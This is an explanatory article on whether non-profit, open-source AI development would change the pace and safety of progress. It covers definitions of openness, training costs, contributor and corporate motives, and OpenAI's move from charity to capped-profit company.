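# Free and open-source AI development with no profit motive: effects on the pace of progress and on safety

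## What "free", "open-source" and "without profit" mean in AI

Free and open-source AI development without a profit motive means building AI models without expecting to earn money from them, and letting anyone use, copy and change them. A few groups work roughly this way, including a partnership of Swiss public universities and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which the technology news site GeekWire describes as a Seattle nonprofit with a team of roughly 200. Most advanced AI comes from companies, though, and nobody knows whether the technology would have advanced as fast, or more safely, if charities, universities and volunteers had built it instead.

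People who argue about free, open-source and non-profit AI often misunderstand each other because these terms have several meanings. "Free" can refer to price or to what users are permitted to do. "Open" covers anything from a single downloadable file to the complete record of how a model was made. An organisation can operate without profit while its staff earn salaries and compete hard for recognition.

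### How developers make a large model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a long calculation that uses millions to trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the search for good values for these numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

Developers start pretraining with random weights and a huge collection of text, the training data, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares that prediction with the actual token, then adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct token more probable. After billions or trillions of tokens, this produces a base model. It can continue almost any text plausibly, but it makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question by writing more questions.

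Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, an announcement from November 2026, describes five small models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 pretrained the smallest on 423 billion tokens and the largest on 5.07 trillion. It then added 100 billion carefully chosen tokens, and another 100 billion to let the models handle longer texts. Pretraining the smallest took about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, while the largest took about a week on sixteen such machines, or roughly 110 times as much chip time.

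Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the corrections. By that rule, the largest Olmicro model took roughly 8.5 × 10²² calculations. A model's capability also depends on training methods, which improve over time. Improvements that give the same capability for less compute are called algorithmic progress. For instance, Ai2 reports that its largest Olmicro model roughly equals SmolLM3, a slightly bigger model from the company Hugging Face, after training on less than half as many tokens.

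Developers then turn the base model into something people can use, a stage called post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers, and often by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts many problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Ai2 used the base models in its *Olmo 3* family, released in November 2025, to make one version that reasons at length before answering and another for quick chat. This stage can also be expensive. Ai2 later extended a single reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 chips.

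Developers also build many of their safeguards into the model during post-training, by teaching it to refuse requests for help with serious harm. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add filters and monitoring.

The last step is release, where the developer decides who gets what.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats this as the dividing line because people who have the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further on their own data, without paying for the original training. The download does not include the filters on the developer's servers, and CSET points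 out that the developer cannot take the model back. Much of the argument over open weights is therefore about marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it.

A model's weights are a file of several billion numbers that does not show which texts went into training or what the developers filtered out. The European Open Source AI Index, an academic project that grades models on their openness, calls weights "the most inscrutable component". A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and usually with intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Ai2 published 1,707 checkpoints for Olmicro. Researchers can use checkpoints to find the point at which an ability first appeared, or restart training from there with one thing changed, which they can't do with the finished weights alone.

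Companies commonly call all of this "open source". People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, concedes that in AI the phrase primarily refers to open weights. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects to that usage and has written a separate Open Source AI Definition. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms practical, the developer has to publish three things:

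- the parameters;
- the complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it;
- "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item is the contested one, because a developer can satisfy it without releasing all the data. Critics say that outsiders then cannot fully reproduce or check the model. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends the rule by citing data that developers may lawfully train on but not share, such as medical records and some copyrighted text. OSI argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Developers must therefore share whatever they legally can, say where to get data that is public or for sale, and describe the rest in detail. These terms seem fair to someone who wants to build a similar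 model, but less so to someone trying to find out whether a model has memorised private records. OSI itself accepts that shareable data is the best basis for study. A fully open model, as defined above, goes somewhat further than OSI requires.

Hardly any prominent model provides even the data information. In *The state of open source AI* (2026), Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe that OSI's definition calls for. Mozilla muddles the audit by printing, alongside this result, the ten criteria of OSI's older software definition, which has no data requirement. The finding applies to well-known releases but not to every open model, since Mozilla's own introduction praises the Swiss consortium for releasing weights, data and training code.

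A permissive licence alone does not make an AI model open source under the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition, because the licence covers what the developer chose to publish and does not oblige them to publish the rest. OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) found that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report had an approved open-source licence, but added that this does not mean they meet the definition.

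A closed chatbot may cost nothing to use and still give its users no right to inspect or change it. An open-weight model costs nothing to download, but somebody has to pay for the machines that run it. In the developer survey that Mozilla cites, 27% of respondents named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, more than named any other challenge.

### What a developer releases, and why the developer works

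Openness describes what a developer releases. Whether a developer is commercial depends on why it does the work and who keeps any surplus. A non-commercial developer is a charity, university, public body or volunteer group that does not seek profit from its models. Openness and commercial status are independent, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Commercial developer | Non-commercial developer |
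|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | Anthropic's Claude Fable models | No well-known current example |
| **Open (at least the weights)** | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Ai2's Olmo 3; the Swiss Apertus 1.5 |

Releasing a model's weights for free can be part of a for-profit business, as it is at Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the company published the weights of Kimi K3 in July along with a technical report. It also sells access to the model for a third of what Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.

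By contrast, ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, develop Apertus with the national supercomputing centre CSCS (2026), which trained it on a public machine in Lugano. The project still has a commercial tie, as the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, lists the telecoms company Swisscom as its strategic partner.

A developer can have no profit motive and still keep its model closed. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full weights for fear of misuse, releasing them in stages over the following months. A government laboratory that built a model purely for its own use would also fall into this category.

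Whether a developer seeks profit also doesn't predict how open its releases will be. When volunteers tested OSI's definition on existing models, Google's T5 passed, as did OLMo from Ai2 and Pythia from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. BLOOM, built by a large volunteer collaboration called BigScience, did not pass, although OSI thought it probably would with different legal terms. BigScience had listed forbidden uses in BLOOM's licence, and OSI's definition doesn't allow such restrictions, however well meant.

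### Where the four groups stand in December 2026

Closed commercial models make up the frontier, the most capable models in existence at a given time. Mozilla found on 1 September that the top four models on a widely used index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis were closed and the next four were open. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the open-closed lag, the time an open-weight model needs to match a closed one, has averaged about four months this year.

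The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index when its weights came out in July, and in November Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily calls the largest open model in the world. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing models, and 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a Hugging Face report, says that Chinese models also hold most of the places among the site's favourites. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family.

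Non-commercial developers are further back. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, forty times as many. That ratio overstates the difference in computation because Kimi K3 uses only part of its weights for any one token, but Kimi K3 is still a much larger project. The Swiss team behind Apertus claims only to compete with top open models of equal size. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, counted more than four million downloads and some real uses, but found that weaknesses on key tasks still held it back. Ai2 presented Olmo 3 as narrowing the gap to the best open-weight models of similar scale, such as Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

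Ranking the same developers by openness nearly reverses the order. The European Open Source AI Index, which appears to list models from most to least open, begins with a Chinese university's YuLan, followed by Apertus, BigScience's BLOOMZ and Ai2's OLMo. Qwen is near the bottom. So people who cite Kimi or Qwen as proof of what free AI development can achieve are offering evidence about open weights, but very little about development without profit.

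### Three versions of the counterfactual

"What if AI developers did not work for profit?" could mean that one developer gives up profit while the others continue to seek it. This is the only version anyone can observe, since Ai2 and the Swiss universities already develop AI without seeking profit, alongside companies that do. Some of what a non-commercial laboratory achieves today depends on commercial spending. Ai2 trains on Nvidia's chips, and the European index lists Meta's Llama 3.1 as the base model for Tülu, another of Ai2's model families. The field as a whole would probably not slow much if one company gave up profit, unless its free models took so many customers from its rivals that investors lost interest, a possibility that CSET raises.

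"Without profit" could also mean that the whole field gives up profit. Developers would then have no company models to build on, and governments, donors or the developers themselves would have to pay for the computers. This could have a very large effect on speed, even if the effect of one company leaving the market is close to zero. The effects on safety might also be opposite. A careful company that leaves may lose its customers to a careless one, but if every company left, no developer would risk losing customers by testing for another month. No country has tried this with modern AI, so the evidence has to come from other sciences and from formal models.

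The strictest meaning of "without profit" rules out fame as well. Academics and non-profits compete without any prospect of profit, largely for priority, the scientific credit for being first to a result. Ai2 used the language of that competition when it announced Olmo 3, claiming the "best" and "strongest" fully open models of their size. Removing credit would remove another reason to hurry, but also one of the main reasons to publish at all. A salaried engineer at a charity can still work forty hours a week without owning a share in anything or putting their name on the work. Without wages, AI development would depend on people who could afford to do it in their spare time.

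## Why people and companies build AI and give it away

Without profit or fame, people would have fewer reasons to build AI models, but curiosity, a belief that the technology matters, worry about its dangers, and public policy would remain. Economists have studied similar motives for more than twenty years in ordinary open-source software, which anyone may copy for free. Much of what they learned applies to AI, although training a large model costs far more than writing a program.

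### What programmers gain from unpaid work

By the late 1990s much of the internet ran on free programs. One of them, Sendmail, handled an estimated 80% of email traffic in 1998. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, asked why skilled people would write such programs without pay, and answered with standard labour economics. A programmer joins a project only if it leaves them better off overall:

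net benefit = (current benefit − current cost) + delayed reward

The current benefit to the programmer includes any wages and the use of the program itself. For example, system administrators who were struggling with the same problems at work started Apache, a free program for running websites. The programmer mainly gives up time that could have gone to something else, which matters less if the work is fun. The delayed reward can be a better job, shares in a company, venture capital or the respect of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole group these delayed rewards under one "signaling incentive" because the programmer earns them all by showing talent to an audience.

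This incentive is strongest when the audience can see the work, when effort strongly affects the result, and when the result shows who is talented. Open-source software meets these conditions well because outsiders can read the code, see who wrote each part and judge how hard the problem was, whereas a company's customers see only the finished product. As the theory predicts, programmers prefer to work where other programmers are watching, so they favour operating systems and programming languages over documentation, technical support and simple interfaces.

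Hann and colleagues later tested the idea on contributors to three Apache projects between 1998 and 2002. Contributing more did not raise a programmer's wages, but programmers who reached a higher rank in the Apache community earned 13% to 27% more, even after accounting for experience. That fits the theory because employers can easily interpret a rank, although they may also have been paying for skill they observed directly.

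Without the prospect of wages or recognition, programmers would write software only when its usefulness and the pleasure of the work justified the time. Those reasons are enough for plenty of small programs. A large language model is harder because somebody also has to pay for the training compute, and volunteers can't easily divide up a training run. Lerner and Tirole thought open source depended on breaking a project into small tasks that people could do separately. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports that in AI, a small group with access to the machines usually does the pretraining, and most outsiders join after release.

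The economist Justin Johnson modelled a group of programmers who could each volunteer to write a program that would benefit them all. He showed that a larger group is not always more likely to produce the program, because each member has more reason to wait for somebody else to do the work.

### What contributors say about pay

In 2020 the Linux Foundation, an industry-funded body that supports open-source projects, and a Harvard laboratory surveyed 1,196 contributors to free and open-source software. Their top motives were adding a feature or fix they needed, enjoyment of learning, and doing creative or enjoyable work (Linux Foundation, 2020). The motive they most often ranked among their three weakest was getting paid, even if they were paid, according to an article about the survey on the website of InApps, a software firm.

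Yet about 75% of the respondents had full-time jobs, and just over half were paid specifically to write open-source software. In the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Jobs Remain Secure During COVID-19 Pandemic and More Findings* (2020), 56% said open-source work had been important in getting their current job, and 55% felt it had raised their salary or otherwise improved their prospects. Many contributors therefore received the delayed reward that Lerner and Tirole describe, whether or not it was their motive.

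These answers don't show how many people would keep contributing if the pay stopped. Respondents may have played down money because other motives sound better. An engineer who would gladly write code for free still has to pay rent, so a salary can make the work possible without being the reason for it. The survey also covered only current contributors, so it missed anyone who had already quit because they couldn't afford to continue.

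Respondents spent an average of only 2.27% of their contribution time on security and showed little desire to spend more. Lerner and Tirole's theory would predict this if few people notice security work until it fails.

### Reputation and pay in open AI research

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects and heard many of the same motives. An interviewee from BigScience, the volunteer collaboration behind the BLOOM model, said that open-source communities and laboratories release models partly to win recognition and show who is "on top of their game". A developer at the Thai company SCB 10X said that nobody talks about a model that stays inside a company. Another, from the African research community Masakhane, said that open work attracts citations, which academics need for their careers.

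Some developers also love the work. An interviewee at the Chinese company Ant Group guessed that half of China's open-source AI community were PhD students working sixteen hours a day with "full passion". But PhD students will soon be looking for jobs, so they also have more to gain than most from a good reputation.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training for Ai2's Olmo models, described reputation and money as competing motives when he left the institute in 2026. In *Farewell Ai2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he attributed much of his rise to more senior scientists moving to closed laboratories, which left a gap that he and a few others could fill. He thinks people gain the most, "at least in reputation", by building something different from what everyone else is building. He also says that many people who once wanted to be professors now feel they have to chase money, and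 that he came very close to joining them. He adds that some of those who remain may get offers they can't refuse for their families' sake.

This is one person's account, and few researchers have a widely read newsletter to build a name with. Still, it suggests that open research already depends heavily on credit, because it can't match the salaries at closed laboratories. If credit disappeared while those salaries remained, open projects would probably lose more people than the companies would. Researchers would have less reason to leave open projects if the salaries disappeared too.

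### EleutherAI and the safety case for release

In 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, then the largest language model of its kind, but did not release the weights. That July, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to replicate the model openly. They called the group EleutherAI. Leahy said in the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* that it began as a pandemic hobby project.

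Most of EleutherAI's early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a history by people who took part. Nobody paid them directly. A member with an idea would often run the first experiments alone, then recruit volunteers from the public chat and ask for time on the group's shared machines. Members worked this way to assemble the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, and to train a series of models with 1.3 to 20 billion parameters. The last of these, GPT-NeoX-20B, was the largest publicly available English language model when it came out in early 2022.

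EleutherAI's founders thought models like GPT-3 were the future of AI and wanted to study them. Stella Biderman, one of the group's leaders, said in a statement to the US Senate that they founded it because withholding GPT-3 had stifled research on the model's capabilities, limitations and biases. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, Leahy called building such a model an "arbitrage opportunity", meaning that a large model is very expensive to build but makes a lot of research possible once it exists.

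EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* also gives a safety argument. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. GPT-3 was already in use without catastrophe, so the group was confident that another model of that size would not be "world-endingly dangerous". It also believed that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing its paper, which showed any well-funded organisation that the method worked. Withholding the weights would therefore hinder researchers without stopping the most dangerous users, who could pay for their own model.

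However, EleutherAI would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. In a comment on the forum post *How harmful are improvements in AI*, an EleutherAI member argued that the group's releases added little to dangerous capabilities, partly because of how far it was behind the frontier.

This reasoning is persuasive for a group that copies what a company has already built, but it would not work for whoever built the most capable model first. If all AI development were non-commercial, a charity or university would build that model, and it could not cite a company's earlier model as evidence that release was safe.

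EleutherAI also shows the limits of volunteering. The group acknowledged that its volunteers relied on computing power donated by companies such as Google and the cloud provider CoreWeave. Phang and colleagues write that some volunteers lost interest or delivered their work late, and that finding ways to reward good contributions was crucial. Members also cared about credit. Because they worked in public, outsiders could publish their ideas without attribution, and members sometimes cited their own tweets to set the record straight. They chose to accept this risk for the sake of openness.

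EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023. It now has 15 full-time and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers.

### How BigScience organised a thousand researchers

BigScience was a larger and more formal project. It brought together more than 1,000 volunteer researchers between May 2021 and July 2022 to train BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023) describes how BigScience's organisers copied the large collaborations of particle physics, genetics and astronomy, where specialised groups share expensive equipment.

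The organisers sent 200 to 300 targeted invitations and then opened the project to others. Ten initial proposals grew into 30 working groups, according to *BigScience* (2022), a case study of the project. Some groups chose the model's architecture or worked out how to train it on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay, while others dealt with data governance, bias or environmental impact. More than 1,200 people eventually registered, and participants wrote an ethical charter to guide their choices, according to *BLOOM* (2022).

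The company Hugging Face backed the BigScience volunteers with between 12 and 45 full-time employees, according to Linåker and colleagues. Only its staff dealt with the people who ran the supercomputer, and its chief science officer had the final say. Even so, an EleutherAI developer told the interviewers that BigScience had relied too much on committees, which took a lot of time and produced compromises.

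The volunteers in the BigScience workshop wanted to learn skills, publish research and help build an open alternative. Some contributors later took code and techniques from the workshop to AI companies such as Mistral and Cohere, and Hugging Face used what it learned to improve its own products. BigScience is good evidence that many researchers will work on a large model without a share of any profit, but much weaker evidence that they could finish one without a company's employees and a government's computer.

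### Why companies give models away

Lerner and Tirole compare a company that releases its code to one that gives away the razor to sell more blades. They argue that releasing code makes sense if free copies increase demand for something else the company sells, and the extra profit exceeds what it could have made by selling the code. A company that is small or falling behind has little to lose, so it should be the most tempted to release.

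Nvidia is the clearest example in AI. It sells the chips that most developers use to train and run models, so it benefits when more people have a model to run, whoever made it. AI World, a site that analyses Hugging Face data in a research programme supported by Nvidia, reported in July 2026 that Nvidia was the largest single contributor of open releases, with more than 600 repositories in a year. The non-profit Ai2 had more than 240. These counts are a poor guide to quality, since a repository may hold a major new model or just a slightly altered copy. Nvidia's rival AMD has released small models called Instella, which it trained on its own chips.

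Alibaba sells cloud computing, and a developer who builds on its Qwen models may well rent its servers too. The company has also invested in chips for running open models in Chinese data centres. Developers had built 2.6 times as many models on Qwen as on all of Meta's models, according to Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research.

Meta, which has no large cloud business, began releasing its models openly partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers and officials, but someone leaked them within about a week. Meta at first tried to get the copies removed, then released Llama 2 openly that July (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the strategy as a "flywheel", in which more users help improve Llama. Free models can also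 hurt competitors that charge for theirs. Meta kept some control through its licence, which requires developers to keep the Llama name on models they derive from Llama and the largest users to request a special licence.

The Chinese startups Moonshot and Z.ai have little to sell besides access to their open models. Anyone with enough chips can offer the same models, which pushes prices down. Research cited by Björkegren found open-weight models available for 70% to 90% less than closed models of equal ability. Openness still makes sense for a company that few foreign customers would otherwise try, because those customers can test the model on their own machines and switch suppliers if they dislike the service.

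DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and had less need of customers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that openness was more cultural than commercial, and that it earned respect and attracted talented people. This motive is closer to Lerner and Tirole's signalling incentive than to giving away one product to sell another, although a company that recruits better researchers may profit from them later.

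Companies can also save money by sharing software they all need. Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer*, an essay defending open-source AI, points out that few firms could build and maintain all their software alone, and that open tools keep them from depending on one supplier. This argument applies better to the software for training models than to the models themselves, which many companies adapt but few improve together.

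### When companies change their minds

If companies release models for commercial reasons, they would be expected to stop when a model becomes worth more kept secret. OpenAI's history is consistent with that. When it was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage researchers to publish their code and would share any patents with the world. It released GPT-1 openly and GPT-2 in stages, but has kept the weights of its main models closed since GPT-3. OpenAI gave the risk of misuse as its reason. Björkegren notes that others saw the change come just as the models became economically useful. Both explanations are plausible, and they are hard to separate because more capable models are worth more money and can also do more harm.

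OpenAI partly reversed course in August 2025, when it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss while keeping its best models closed. Zuckerberg was moving away from openness, and wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

In China, the shift in 2025 was mostly towards openness. Hugging Face (2026) found that Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's R1. MiniMax, which had also favoured closed models, switched to open releases too. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year, more than any other country's.

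Hugging Face also reports that industry's share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to about 37% in 2025, while independent developers' share rose from 17% to 39%. Most of these independent developers compress, adapt and redistribute models that somebody else trained. Their work makes models easier to run on ordinary computers, but it still depends on base models that come mainly from companies.

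Most of those companies give models away for business reasons, so the supply could shrink quickly if those reasons changed. Nvidia would probably be among the last to stop, because it earns money whichever model people run.

### Public money and national policy

Many governments and public institutions want a model that works in their language, runs on domestic machines and doesn't depend on a foreign company. South Korea's programme, launched in mid-2025, picked five companies to produce competitive domestic models. In February 2026, three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at once. The five companies still seek profit, so a national programme is not necessarily non-commercial.

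Public bodies also release models because taxpayers have already paid for them. A developer at the National Library of Norway told Linåker and colleagues that the library publishes whatever it is allowed to because the government funds it. A developer at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS gave a similar reason for releasing Teuken-7B, which took 800,000 hours of chip time to train. AI Singapore describes its models for Southeast Asian languages as public infrastructure, and aims to leave them about 70% complete so that others can finish them for their own needs.

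AI serves some languages poorly because their few speakers are a small market. More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, a project for 101 languages run by the non-profit arm of the company Cohere, and its organisers found speakers of neglected languages especially keen to help. People would still have this motive if nobody could profit from AI, and there might be even more gaps for them to fill. But a government that mainly wants AI to work in its own language has little reason to pay for a frontier model.

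### Believers and investors

Some people who worry about advanced AI think its development is driven more by people who believe in it than by financial incentives. They argue that the founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can, because they thought it was possible and enormously important. For years investors showed little interest. On this view, if those laboratories had closed in 2023, ordinary companies would have kept improving chatbots and might have taken decades longer to reach AGI. If so, removing profit would do little to slow AI as long as the believers kept working on it.

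The early history gives this some support. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and EleutherAI's members volunteered their evenings before ChatGPT existed. Even Nvidia was slow to see the opportunity. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has recalled that in 2009 he recommended Nvidia's products to a large audience of researchers, then asked the company for a free chip and was turned down.

But believers needed a lot of money once progress came to depend on large training runs. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and explained that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Leahy and Black, two of EleutherAI's founders, later started Conjecture, an AI safety company with private investors. These people still believed in AGI and worried about it, but they had concluded that they needed investors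 to work on it at the scale they wanted.

Critics of the believers theory also doubt that the founders were irreplaceable. Several inventors were working on the telephone when Alexander Graham Bell patented it, and somebody would probably have trained large models once powerful chips were plentiful. Since 2023, Alibaba and other companies that didn't start out to build AGI have produced strong models, and the lag of open models behind closed ones has shrunk to about four months. This recent progress is weaker evidence than it seems, because following a leader who has shown that something works is easier than going first. Some of the followers are also believers themselves. DeepSeek's founder, for example, describes AGI as his goal.

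Belief seems to be the best explanation for why a few groups started early and aimed so high, while investors' money explains how they could train such large models and hire so many people. Without that money, the believers would presumably keep trying, on whatever computers they could get from governments and donors. Companies would still have had good reasons to build useful AI if there had been no believers, but perhaps not to aim for AGI so soon.

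The table sorts these motives by whether they would remain in a world without profit, and whether they would remain without fame, meaning credit for one's work.

| Motive | Who acts on it | Survives without profit? | Survives without fame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and enjoyment | EleutherAI's first volunteers; many PhD students | Yes, if somebody covers computing and living costs | Yes |
| Needing the result oneself | Apache's system administrators; speakers of neglected languages | Yes | Yes |
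| Belief in the technology | Founders of OpenAI, EleutherAI and DeepSeek | Yes, but probably at a smaller scale | Yes |
| Studying the dangers | EleutherAI | Yes, with donated or public computers | Mostly, though academics need citations |
| Reputation and later jobs | Researchers at Ai2, BigScience and Masakhane | Partly, since universities and charities also hire | No |
| Selling something else | Nvidia, AMD, Alibaba, Meta | No | Yes, since customers can buy a product without knowing who invented it |
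| Selling access to the model itself | Moonshot, Z.ai | No | Mostly, though publicity brings in customers |
| National policy and public service | Switzerland, Norway, Singapore, South Korea | Yes where public bodies do the work; less so where companies do | Mostly, though governments also want prestige |

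## What non-commercial projects can afford: computing power and staff

Universities, charities and volunteers have trained good language models using roughly $2 million to $12 million worth of computing each. A frontier model probably costs a company hundreds of millions of dollars, including the experiments before the final training run. Non-commercial developers also need people who will work for less than companies pay, and funders who will keep paying after the first model comes out.

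### What a training run costs

Ai2 published an unusually detailed account of what it took to train the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Training used 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for about 56 days, with 47 days for pretraining and its two follow-up stages and nine for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $2.75 million.

The table applies the same price to BLOOM and Apertus, although neither team paid to rent computers for its main training run. The compute figure for Apertus is the Swiss AI Initiative's own estimate. The other two compute figures are based on the rule of six calculations per parameter per token.

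| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.1 million | $2.2 million |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 32 billion | 5.7 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |
| Apertus (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 million | $12 million |

The hours for Olmo 3 include post-training, while the others cover only pretraining. The three teams also used different chips, so the costs are only roughly comparable. BigScience itself valued its grant of computer time at about €3 million. BLOOM has by far the most parameters but took the least compute, because BigScience trained it on much less text.

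Companies rarely disclose what their best models cost, so any figure for the frontier is an estimate. One reference point is 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI and about 15 times the compute used to train Apertus. At the speed Ai2 achieved with Olmo 3, a training run of that size would take about 93 million chip-hours and cost $185 million. Newer chips would take fewer hours but cost more to rent.

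The final run is only part of the expense. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes to exploratory work. If the same share held for a run of 10²⁶ calculations, the whole project would cost about $1 billion. The Swiss figures suggest a similar pattern. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the model's successor, logs about 2 million chip-hours for the main training stages, out of 9 million that the whole project received. Some of the difference went to post-training and to phases missing from the logs. Well-known prices, such as the $5.6 million for DeepSeek's V3, cover only the chip-hours of the training itself.

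Large companies pay for many such efforts at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. In February 2026 Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year. Much of that pays for data centres that Amazon rents to customers, so it isn't a budget for building models, but no charity has comparable funds.

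### What $30 million a year buys

The largest award to a non-commercial developer in this comparison is the $152 million that Ai2 received in 2025 to spend over five years, an average of $30.4 million a year. Nvidia contributed $77 million of the total and the US National Science Foundation contributed the rest.

If Ai2 spent all of that on computing at $2 per chip-hour, it could run about 1,700 H100 chips continuously. In a year, they would do roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, enough to train the larger Olmo 3 eleven times. If 82% went to exploratory work, the rest would cover only two training runs of that size, or one with less than half the compute of Apertus. A single run of 10²⁶ calculations would take six years of the award, even with no experiments beforehand.

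Some of the money also has to go to staff. Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, a job advertisement for a postdoctoral researcher, offers $159,650 a year. Paying 200 people that much would cost $32 million, slightly more than the yearly award. Ai2 has other income, including major funding from a foundation set up under the instructions of its late founder, Paul Allen, so the award doesn't have to cover both computing and wages by itself. Ai2's pay is also good by most standards. Its *Lead Technical Program Manager, Robotics* advertises a base salary of up to $239,760, plus a bonus. But a charity can't offer shares that might make its staff rich. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, revealed in court in 2026 that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion.

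Projects with less money can start from a model somebody else has trained. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the computing power used for several such models. AI Singapore adapted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta to Southeast Asian languages by training it on another 200 billion tokens and then on millions of sample instructions and answers. This took about 76,000 chip-hours, or roughly $150,000 at the price used above. Its adaptation of a smaller Google model took 1,350 chip-hours, or less than $3,000 at the same price.

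This is the cheapest way for a public body to get a useful model in its own language, as long as companies such as Meta and Google keep paying for the pretraining.

### OpenAI's path from charity to company

OpenAI is the best-known charity to have concluded that it couldn't afford its goal. In late 2015, its founders planned to raise $100 million. Co-founder Elon Musk urged them in an email to announce $1 billion instead, "to avoid sounding hopeless", and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide (email published in OpenAI, 2024).

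By 2019 OpenAI had raised about $130 million. OpenAI (2024) put the cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk. Technology companies also gave it more than $100 million in computing credits and discounts, nearly all of it from Microsoft and Google. So even while it was purely a charity, OpenAI relied heavily on the companies it was trying to offer an alternative to.

The founders had thought a charity would be enough because they expected progress to depend mainly on the ideas of top researchers. In early 2017 they began to calculate how much compute AGI might require, and concluded they would need billions of dollars a year.

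In his private notes from that November, Brockman gave a lower estimate of what OpenAI needed at the time. He wrote that it could use at most $150 million in 2018 and that more money wouldn't speed up the work just then. Even $150 million was more than OpenAI received in cash donations in all its years as a pure charity. The notes, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), also record Musk's warning that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a target of $10 billion.

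OpenAI's founders and Musk discussed creating a for-profit company in 2017, but they couldn't agree on who would control it. Musk left in February 2018. That December he wrote to OpenAI that several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

In March 2019 OpenAI set up the investor-funded subsidiary, whose first backers could earn up to 100 times their money. It also wanted to attract employees by offering them shares (OpenAI, 2019). Most OpenAI employees moved to the subsidiary, which had about 100 staff. The charity kept control and was to receive all profits above the caps. The subsidiary raised more than $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft, over seven times what donors had given in cash since 2015.

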